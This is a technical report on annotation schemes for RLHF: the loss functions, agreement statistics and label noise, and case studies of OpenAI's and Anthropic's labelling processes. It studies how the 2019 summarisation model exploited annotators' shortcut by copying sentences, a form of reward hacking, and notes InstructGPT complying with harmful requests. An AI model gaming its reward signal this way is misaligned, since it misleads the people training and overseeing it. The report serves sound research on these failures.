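# Designing Annotation Schemes for Human Feedback in RLHF

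## What an annotation scheme is and how its labels become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write down what a good output is but people can recognise one, as with a faithful summary or a tactful reply. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, and it is now one of several stages in training a language model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes it alongside training on example answers and training on problems whose solutions a computer can check. He writes that RLHF mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

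Annotators, usually paid contractors, supply the judgments. The annotation scheme is the full specification of their labelling task: what to judge, how to record the judgment, and how annotators reach a shared understanding of the task.

### From judgments to a trained model

Most later work follows the loop that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used at OpenAI to train a model that summarises Reddit posts:

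1. A language model that can already do the task passably writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. Annotators read a pair of answers and record which is better.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these records. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher numbers.

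Developers can then repeat the process with answers from the improved model. When several annotators judge the same pair, someone also has to decide whether to combine their labels by majority vote or by recording the share who chose each answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step.

By the time reinforcement learning starts, the annotators have gone home. The reward model scores answers that none of them will ever read, so any mistake it picked up from the labels goes straight into training. Stiennon and colleagues limited the risk with a penalty on drift:

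R = r − β · log(π_new / π_start)

Here r is the reward model's score, and the fraction compares how probable the answer is under the model in training with how probable it was under the starting model. The penalty on an answer's score grows as the two models diverge, and β sets how strong the penalty is. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained only on the kind of answers the annotators saw.

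### The three parts of a scheme

An annotation scheme first sets the criteria for judgment. It may ask for one overall preference, or ask separately about qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The wording of the question also matters. Coyne notes that "Which best fits company policy?" asks annotators to judge on the designers' behalf, while a question about what most people would find offensive asks them to report other people's views. An annotator could honestly answer the two questions differently.

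The form of the record consists of a unit of judgment and a scale. The unit is the piece of output that gets a label, such as a conversation, an answer, a sentence or a step of reasoning. The scale is the set of values the annotator may enter. People use "granularity" and "fine-grained" for both, which causes a lot of confusion. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy that separates how much behaviour one judgment covers from how many options the annotator has. For example, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on every sentence combines a small unit with a coarse scale, while a score from 0 to 100 for a whole conversation combines a large unit with a fine scale. The taxonomy also separates absolute feedback, which concerns one answer on its own, from relative feedback, which compares answers. The rest of this report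 refers to these as ratings and comparisons.

The last part is a shared understanding of what annotators are evaluating, which is the easiest part to leave out because a labelling form works without it. It comes from written instructions, worked examples, feedback on early labels, and calibration, in which annotators practise on the same examples until they apply the criteria in the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes it one of three conditions under which labels mean what developers take them to mean. The other two are that annotators hold views that persist over time and that the interface captures those views without distorting them. The paper says that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet all three conditions, especially where one answer is clearly better, but raises concerns about value-laden and ambiguous cases.

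### What the Bradley-Terry loss keeps and what it discards

A reward model needs a rule that turns "A is better" into numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths imperfectly. Lambert gives it in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

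loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the chosen answer 2 points behind, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore raises the score of the answer labeled as chosen relative to the other, with a stronger push when the model had the order wrong than when it already had it right.

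The loss uses only which answer the annotator preferred. It has no term for how much better that answer was, why the annotator chose it, which sentence decided the matter, or how good either answer was in absolute terms. Both answers may be bad, and Lambert notes that the chosen one is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding 100 to every score would not change it, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point afterwards so that the human-written summaries in their dataset had an average score of zero.

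Nobody records the size of the gap between two answers' scores, so it comes from how often people choose one kind of answer over another. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone picks the clean one, which produces a large gap even though nearly everyone would call the difference trivial. A choice that matters a great deal produces a small gap if annotators split 60 to 40.

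### One pair of answers, recorded five ways

Suppose a user with a Celsius oven asks what to set it to for a cake recipe that says 350 °F. Answer A is "About 177 °C." Answer B is "350 °F is about 200 °C. If you have a fan oven, set it 20 degrees lower. Start checking the cake ten minutes early." The correct conversion is 177 °C, so A is correct but offers nothing more. B gets the number the user asked for wrong but is more useful in every other respect. The annotator notices the error and slightly prefers A.

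| Form of record | What the annotator enters |
|---|---|
| A or B | A |
| Preference strength | A is slightly better |
| Ratings per criterion, 1 to 5 | Accuracy: A 5, B 2. Completeness: A 2, B 4 |
| Marked sentence | First sentence of B: wrong. All others: fine |
| Rubric | Gives 175 to 180 °C (5 points): A met, B not met. Mentions fan ovens (2 points): A not met, B met |

A reward model can learn from the letter alone that this A should score higher than this B, but not whether A won because it was correct or because it was short. A model that has learned to favor short answers fits the label just as well as one that has learned to favor correct temperatures, and only other pairs can distinguish them.

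A label such as "slightly better" records how strongly an annotator prefers a response, as well as which response they prefer. Lambert describes five- and eight-point scales between "A much better" and "B much better", and reports that the most common practice is to reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected before training. This discards the preference strength and wastes the effort annotators spend judging it. Developers can avoid this by using a loss that includes a term for preference strength.

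Rating each criterion separately means annotators don't have to make an unrecorded trade-off between accuracy and completeness. A reward model can learn a score for each, and the designers can set the weights later. With equal weights, A wins by 7 to 6, but if completeness counts double, B wins by 10 to 9 on the same labels. But ratings depend on annotators using the scale the same way. If one annotator's 4 is another's 3, comparing their ratings is misleading. Choosing the better of two responses doesn't require annotators to agree on what a 4 means.

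When annotators mark individual sentences, the reward model can score B's three sentences separately, lowering the score for the one about the temperature without penalizing the fan-oven advice. To train on these labels, developers replace the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary right-or-wrong classification loss at the end of each sentence or step. Annotators can't mark omissions this way, so the labels don't capture the fault in A, which is a missing sentence.

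With the rubric, A gets 5 points of 7 and B gets 2. Grading still involves a trade-off between accuracy and completeness, but the rubric's writer settled it before seeing either answer. A person or another model can use the same list to grade a third answer to the question, which is why some developers use rubrics directly as rewards. B's tip about checking the cake early gets no points because it isn't on the list.

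### Reliability, validity and the trouble with raw agreement

These records are of little use if the same annotator a week later, or a colleague, would have entered something different. Reliability is whether repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree, and validity is whether the judgments measure the quality the designers meant to measure.

Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One annotator saw the same greeting with the same stock reply three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. "Hi there!" gives an annotator almost nothing to judge, but the inconsistency was not limited to greetings. In a fifth of the 683 cases where one annotator had scored two near-identical items, the scores differed by 15 points or more.

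Invalidity is harder to detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can apply their own reading consistently and pass every retest, even though at least two of them are measuring something the designers did not intend. The instructions need rewriting when annotators merely interpret the word differently, but if they differ in their values, developers might instead want a model that adapts to different users.

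In practice, developers mostly report agreement between annotators. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same label. Some of it would occur if both labelled at random, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, computed from how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so p_o is 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so p_e is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is 0.33 / 0.48, or 0.69.

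Raw agreement and kappa can differ greatly. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences when they should and set them aside when they shouldn't. Two annotators checked 200 of its items, judging, among other things, whether each item made a properly controlled comparison. On that question, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which gives a raw agreement of 99.5% but a kappa of 0.

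The arithmetic is correct. An annotator who accepts every item will agree with one who accepts 99.5% of them exactly 99.5% of the time, whatever the items are like, so chance agreement is also 0.995 and kappa is zero. Lu and colleagues explain that agreement on the dominant label does not establish agreement on the exceptions. When annotators judged whether the user's request was natural and answerable, one rejected three of 400 situations and the other rejected six different ones, so raw agreement was 97.75% but kappa was slightly below zero. When they judged whether the preference applied in a given situation, the design called for "yes" in about half the cases, and 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985.

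A kappa of 0 shows that the 99.5% agreement is no evidence that the two annotators would recognise the same bad item. It doesn't show that they were careless, because one rejection in 200 items leaves hardly anything to measure. To interpret an agreement figure for harmful answers, for example, readers need to know how many of the answers were harmful.

Coyne argues that agreement among annotators is a sensible measure when they stand in for the designers or report on a matter of fact, but that high agreement should not be the goal when their job is to represent a population that disagrees.

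### Random errors and shared mistakes

Suppose that one of two answers really is better, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Over many annotators, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the reward model's predicted probability equals the share who picked it, σ(gap) = p. Solving for the gap gives

r_better − r_worse = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is 1.21 when p is 77% and 0.53, less than half as large, when p is 63%. At 50% the gap is zero, so the labels give no information about which answer is better. As long as p is above 50%, the gap has the right sign and extra labels help. A majority of three independent annotators picks the better answer 87% of the time when p is 77%, and 69% of the time when p is 63%.

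An agreement rate can differ from p because two people also agree when both are wrong. In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, so p is 77% if the researchers' choice defines "better". But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If they are equally fallible, 73% agreement means that each of them is right about 84% of the time.

During reinforcement learning, the reward gap is weighed against the penalty on drift. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e^(gap/β). With β at 1, that is a factor of 3.3 for the 77% annotators and 1.7 for the 63% ones. If every gap shrank in proportion, developers could get the same model back by lowering β, but noise isn't uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts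 draw more disagreement. Gaps shrink most on those prompts, so training has the strongest effect on distinctions that were already easy.

Still, reward models can learn from labels with a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomized a growing share of the training labels and measured the effect on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half, 0.722 with three quarters, and 0.532, about what guessing gives, with all of them random. Accuracy fell least on safety comparisons and more on hard chat and reasoning questions. Developers can also correct for random errors if they know the error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a loss that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels and works for any flip rate below one half.

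No such correction exists for a mistake that annotators share. In the oven example, suppose nine annotators in ten don't check the conversion and prefer B because it is longer and friendlier. The fitted gap is then ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, which is wider than either gap above and favours the wrong temperature. Any two of these annotators agree 82% of the time, which would look excellent in a paper. Hiring more of them would only make the estimate of the wrong gap more precise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful among the common errors in preference data.

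Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, state that influences on annotators behave like noise if they are independent and centred on the true preference, so averaging reduces them. An influence that persistently pushes judgments the same way survives averaging and enters the reward. They hypothesise that sustained stress among annotators is such an influence and propose a way to test this, but have no measurements yet. Ghafouri and colleagues measured a one-sided error in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, though nobody has yet shown that such filtering yields a better reward model.

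Calibration is therefore riskier than it looks. Practising on shared examples helps annotators agree, but if the examples favour long, confident answers, they will agree on the wrong criterion while every agreement statistic improves. Giving an annotator the same item twice won't reveal the problem, because they will misread the criteria the same way each time. Designers can compare a sample of labels with their own considered verdicts, which Coyne calls gold-standard labels, provided those verdicts are sound. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing annotators about what they took the criteria to mean.

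## OpenAI's summary comparisons, 2019 and 2020: one task with and without a shared understanding

OpenAI paid contractors to compare summaries of Reddit posts in 2019, and did so again in 2020 with many of the same researchers. The model trained on the first round of comparisons learned to copy sentences out of the post. For the second round, the researchers rebuilt the labelling process so that annotators would share their understanding of a good summary. Other things changed too, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but both papers include enough agreement figures for a fairly close comparison.

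### The 2019 scheme

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Both datasets come with reference summaries written by people. On Reddit these are the "TL;DR" lines that posters add, and for news they are the highlights that the site ran with the article. Annotators read a text and four machine-written summaries, then picked the best. Showing four summaries let annotators judge more of them for each text they read.

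An earlier version of the task used ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped the ratings because two good annotators would often use the scale differently, and because scores drifted as annotators got used to the changing model. Scores could also bunch up around 7 and 8, and then an annotator who wasn't reading carefully could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

The written instructions for Reddit posts are very short: a good summary is useful, accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that isn't in the text. The news version adds a rule against quotations that don't appear word for word in the article. Ziegler and colleagues write that they also told annotators to penalise redundancy, although the printed instructions don't mention it. Neither version mentions copying. The annotators also had about 100 example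 comparisons labelled by the researchers.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ran quality control. It taught the task to a few trusted annotators, collected items on which several of them agreed, and mixed these into the real work as test questions. Freelancers who did badly on them lost the job. Scale sometimes also checked against a small number of the researchers' own labels, but the main filter measured agreement with other annotators. If the trusted annotators had misunderstood the task, the filter would have selected people who misunderstood it in the same way.

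Labels also typically had to come back in about 30 minutes, because the researchers wanted judgments of the newest version of the model while it was still training, according to OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels.

### The model that learned to copy

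After 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It copied selectively, skipping openings such as "hi" or "hello". A majority of three annotators preferred the model's summary to the reference summary for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But annotators preferred the output of a program that copies the first three sentences to the trained model's summary for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

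The annotators behind those win rates worked under the same instructions as in training. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", since it shows that the model learned what annotators reward but not whether they reward the right thing. The researchers thought these annotators were not rewarding the right thing. OpenAI reports that the researchers found the reference summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

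The paper offers two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 copied some of the time before any training, and its copied summaries were accurate, so annotators who followed the instructions rewarded copying. On this account, the fault lay in the criteria. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate the reference summaries.

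That doesn't explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to reference summaries that the researchers also considered accurate. The second explanation is that annotators wanted to work fast and had found a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it." An annotator can see in seconds that a sentence appears in the post, but needs much longer to judge whether a paraphrase is faithful.

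The two problems would need different fixes. An instruction to penalise copying might fix the first, but it wouldn't help with annotators who skim for matching sentences, because they have stopped applying the criteria. Ziegler and colleagues report no interviews with annotators or records of how they worked that could show how much each explanation contributed.

Later evidence makes the shortcut a less convincing explanation for news than for Reddit. In 2020, a new and much better trained group of annotators also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 cases where the preference was strongest and concluded that the annotators were reasonable. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. On Reddit, however, copying the opening of the post did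 poorly with the new annotators. The 2020 project had filtered out some of the worse reference summaries, which explains part of the reversal but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The 2019 agreement figures also suggest that the annotators had a standard of their own, although the margins of error are wide enough that the pattern could be chance. On 100 Reddit items, a researcher and an annotator chose the same summary 38±5% of the time, where random picking would give 25%. (The paper's main text puts this at 46%, but its appendix lists 46% as the agreement between two annotators.) Two researchers agreed 61±5% of the time. If annotators had been applying the researchers' standard and making random errors, they should have agreed more often with a researcher, who makes fewer errors, than with one another. They did so on an easier task in the same study, picking the most positive continuation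 of a story, where they matched researchers 44% of the time and one another 38%. On the Reddit items, they matched researchers 38% of the time and one another 46%.

### How the 2020 project taught the task

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which announced the second study, says annotators in the first study "often gave high ratings to summaries we thought were average". For the second study, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour.

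The researchers first did many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few annotators to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and only after that drafted instructions for everyone else. The instructions describe six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Essence comes with the question "is the summary a good representation of the post?" Like the 2019 list, this one has no rule against copying. The researchers also warned annotators that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and told them they would learn this through practice and feedback.

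The list ranks essence above accuracy but doesn't specify how much inaccuracy to allow in a fuller summary, as one of the published comparisons shows. In it, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that trying on wedding dresses will make her cry and offend her future mother-in-law, and she is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both the dresses and the bridal party but says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is entirely accurate but mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law. Annotators preferred the first summary by four to three.

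New annotators learned to make such judgments in a paid training period, during which they all labelled the same comparisons. For some comparisons, the researchers immediately told them which summary they had chosen themselves and why. Explaining a particular choice can teach annotators a lot that a list of qualities can't, such as whether a small invented detail is worse than a missing main point. The researchers kept the annotators who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with them.

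In the main task, annotators first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. Stiennon and colleagues call these "naive interpretations". Someone who has just read the post behind a summary like "Told her about it and now she won't talk to me" knows who "her" is and what "it" was, and may not notice that the summary doesn't say. Writing the interpretation first reveals these gaps. Annotators also can't look for copied sentences before they see the post.

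Annotators then read the post and recorded their choice on a 9-point scale, running from confidence that one summary was better to confidence that the other was. The scale measured certainty, which differs from strength of preference because an annotator can be sure that one summary is only slightly better. The reward model's loss did not use the degree of certainty.

Most comparisons had only one annotator, but 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the overlap to see who disagreed with whom, and showed annotators their disagreements so that they could improve. The researchers also occasionally labelled items themselves and compared each annotator's choices with theirs. They fired the weakest performers and kept the good ones for the whole project.

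Annotators could also ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours and sometimes in one-on-one video calls. An accident in the 2019 study shows why it is useful for annotators to be able to contact the researchers. A bug reversed the sign of the reward on the story-continuation task while the researchers slept. Because the instructions had told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers found out when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any annotator halt training could have prevented the accident.

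The last component was a check for drift, a gradual change in how annotators apply the criteria as they gain experience or as new people join. Most batches included some comparisons between reference summaries and summaries from the supervised model, which was trained only to imitate reference summaries. If annotators began to favour one side more often than before, the likely cause was a change in the annotators. The share of comparisons in which they preferred each side stayed about constant. Like a retest, though, this check can't detect a misreading of the criteria that was present from the start.

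### Agreement in the two rounds

The 77±2% agreement between annotators and researchers in 2020 comes from pairs of summaries by a single supervised model. Setting it against the 38% of 2019 would exaggerate the improvement, because picking at random matches another person half the time with two options and only a quarter of the time with four. The formula for kappa corrects for this:

2019: (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.17

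2020: (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

| Who is compared | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two annotators | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |

Even after the correction, 0.3 may not mean the same thing with two options as with four. But while the annotators' agreement with the researchers tripled, the researchers' agreement with one another was nearly the same in both rounds, at 0.48 and 0.46, so the new format doesn't seem to have made agreement much easier in general.

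In 2020, annotators also agreed with researchers more than with one another, the reverse of the 2019 pattern. Some of that gap may reflect which pairs were counted, because the researchers' figures leave out pairs on which either person was indifferent. Across all the training data, the two rates were about equal, at 73% and 72%. Either way, the 2020 results show no sign that annotators shared a standard the researchers didn't.

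The researchers introduced onboarding, naive interpretations, feedback and hourly pay together, and nobody tested them separately, so it is harder to say how much each step improved the labelling. They also stopped collecting labels during training and instead sent out large batches, retraining between them. This gave them time to find problems before a model learned from the labels.

The trained models differ in more ways. GPT-2 had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while the 2020 models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion. Reinforcement learning in 2020 also began from a supervised model, which could already paraphrase. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this in 2019, without changing the labelling scheme, whole-sentence copying dropped from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news.

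A better test of the labels is whether training on them made a model copy more than it did before. OpenAI's figures show that the supervised model copied about 3% of its sentences on Reddit and 16% on news, and that training on the 2019 labels roughly doubled both rates. Stiennon and colleagues used a different measure, the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear in the post in the same order. Training on the 2020 labels moved this share from 49% to 53% in the smaller model and from 49% to 46% in the larger one. Training on these labels therefore increased copying little, if at all.

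Researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed, so some of the ordinary disagreement must come from things a conversation can fix, such as a missed detail or an ambiguous phrase. But after talking, their judgments were no longer independent, and one may have given way to another. The 95% figure shows that researchers could reach a common answer, which is what calibration needs, but it doesn't show that they would have reached it separately.

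The researchers' judgments are the standard for all these figures. Stiennon and colleagues defend this for summaries because they consider it fairly straightforward to say what makes one good. They say it would probably be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, and that people from the affected groups should then help define good behaviour and do the labelling.

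### What three votes add

Two annotators agreed only 72% of the time, so combining several labels should help. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, for comparisons that enough people had labelled, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

This is less than simple probability would suggest. If the researcher's choice were always right, and each annotator independently matched it 72% of the time, a majority of three would match it whenever all three were right or exactly two were:

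0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

The missing four points could mean that annotators' errors overlap. Annotators might share a bias, or they might find the same pairs difficult. If they were right 94% of the time on half the pairs and guessed on the other half, they would average 72%. Voting would raise accuracy to 99% on the easy half and leave it at 50% on the hard half, so the majority would be right only 74% of the time, even without a shared bias.

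The other possibility is that the researchers are wrong. By the earlier calculation, their 73% agreement with one another means that each was right about 84% of the time. An annotator who matches such a researcher 72% of the time must be right about 82% of the time, because some of the mismatches are the researcher's mistakes. A majority of three such annotators would be right 92% of the time and would match a researcher 78% of the time, almost exactly the rate Stiennon and colleagues found.

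So the researchers' errors could explain nearly all of the shortfall. The calculation takes the 73% from a different set of comparisons and assumes that nobody's errors overlap, so it can't rule out overlap. Another set of comparisons in the paper fits the calculation about as well. In that set, groups of at least three annotators matched researchers 84±3% of the time, against 78±2% for single annotators. If there were a fixed right answer, the expected figure for groups of three would be 87%, which is within the margin of error. And 84% is about the highest match rate any vote could reach against researchers who are right 84% of the time.

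A better test would compare the vote with labels that researchers had agreed on through discussion. If the vote of three annotators still fell well short of the prediction, overlapping errors would be the more likely cause.

The project usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. The paper doesn't report what the same money would have achieved if spent on having a second or third person label each comparison.

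### Throwing labels away

Another way to get cleaner data is to remove doubtful labels, which the researchers could find in two ways. For each annotator, they worked out a confidence level above which they expected the annotator to agree with them 80% of the time. They also knew which annotators agreed with them least.

Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the weaker annotators didn't help either. Both results are consistent with errors being mostly random, since even the least proficient annotators agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. The annotators had already passed a selection test, so these results are weak evidence about filtering an unscreened crowd.

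The researchers did use the confidence levels when choosing between reward models, which they tested only on high-confidence labels. A doubtful label can still help in training, but it is a poor test of a model's accuracy.

### The preference for length

Even after careful onboarding, annotators had a strong tendency to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the maximum length. Annotators chose the larger model's summaries over the reference summaries 70% of the time, and OpenAI estimates that this would have been 65% at equal length.

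The reward model favored longer summaries even more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries, then tested whether human judges and reward models preferred the improved versions. When the improvement made the summary longer, human judges and the larger reward model both preferred it 89% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, humans preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model 66%.

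It is debatable whether the annotators were wrong to favor longer summaries. The limit was 48 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), and a summary that uses all of them can cover more of the post. Concision was fifth on the published list of qualities, and the list didn't include a rule for how much extra coverage justifies how many extra words. High agreement between annotators and researchers wouldn't reveal a problem if the researchers liked longer summaries too.

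*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used a similar training process and many of the same annotators, but changed the question to how good each summary was for its length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, annotators were to imagine that each writer had been given exactly that many tokens, and to say who had used them better. With this question, length had no significant effect on judged quality, and annotators agreed on the relative quality of the model's book summaries nearly 80% of the time. Wu and colleagues didn't test the old wording alongside the new one, and passages from novels aren't Reddit posts, so the new question may not fully explain these results.

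## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, 2022: written criteria or the annotators' own

A good summary of a Reddit post is fairly easy to define. Criteria for a general assistant are harder to write because they must cover tasks as different as writing a story, giving legal advice, and responding to someone who wants to rob a bank. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a scheme for training such an assistant. OpenAI gave its annotators written definitions, with rules for cases where the criteria conflict. Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" mean.

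### OpenAI's definitions and rules for conflicts

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company chose about 40 contractors through a four-part screening. Candidates flagged sensitive text, defined as text that could provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked answers by quality. The researchers compared both sets of labels with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question to find people who could together cover a wide range. It looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade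 of 6 for the written answers, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

The instructions list three criteria. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, which can mean answering the question they meant to ask, or asking for clarification if the request is too confusing. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should say that she didn't, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. A harmless answer doesn't harm people physically, psychologically or socially, and doesn't damage property, the environment or important institutions.

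For InstructGPT, OpenAI gave annotators rules for trading off one quality against another, whereas in 2020 it had told its summary annotators that there were no hard and fast ones. In the final evaluation of the models, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. An annotator could rank a less truthful or more harmful answer first only if it was much more helpful, its fault was slight, and the task wasn't a high-stakes one such as therapy or a loan application. If two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, the one more likely to harm an end user ranked lower. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

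These rules narrow the annotator's choice but still leave a lot to judgment. Of the two answers about the cake recipe, A gives only the correct temperature, while B gets it wrong by 23 degrees but adds good advice. Baking isn't a high-stakes domain, so B could win if the annotator considers it much more helpful and the error slight. Another careful annotator could apply the same rule and choose A.

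During training, OpenAI had put helpfulness first, so the reward model learned the opposite order of priorities from the one annotators used to grade the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. How much a model should refuse depends on the application, and training it to refuse might lead it to turn down innocent requests too. The researchers left those decisions for later work.

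The resulting model usually did what users asked, even when this could lead to harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps its greatest limitation. When they explicitly told it to write something toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The order of the criteria probably contributed to this, but a model that gets better at following instructions in general will also get better at following harmful ones.

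### Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking

Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36, minus any ties. Ranking takes less work per comparison because the annotator reads the prompt only once. But the 36 comparisons are not independent, because the eight between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. An annotator who misunderstands the prompt can get most of them wrong.

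The overlap also caused the reward model to overfit. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model could train on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass, and it learned the particular examples at the expense of predicting new ones. The researchers solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaging their losses, so a ranking of nine answers carried no more weight than a ranking of four.

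Annotators also gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it made something up, denigrated a protected class or gave harmful advice. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings and used the yes-or-no labels to find out what had improved. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, for example, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Most of the harm categories came up too rarely to show a difference between models.

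The InstructGPT researchers originally asked labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. A toxic paragraph, for example, is harmful in a customer chat but useful for training a toxicity detector. They instead asked whether the answer contained violence, which is easier to see.

### Anthropic's reasons for leaving the words open

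*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts while chatting with the model. At each turn, an annotator saw two possible replies, picked one, and continued the conversation from it. In one task, annotators asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, a practice known as red-teaming.

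This arrangement has an advantage over OpenAI's, because an annotator who has written a request knows what it was for. About four-fifths of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model came from customers, and annotators had to guess what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may sometimes have guessed wrong.

Bai and colleagues had several reasons for not defining "helpful" and "harmful". They wanted to find out whether the training method worked, which didn't require settling how an assistant should behave. They also thought that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize", and that a detailed definition would interfere with those intuitions. Finally, they hoped that a large and varied dataset, together with the wisdom of the crowd, would be as good value for money as a smaller, more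 carefully checked one.

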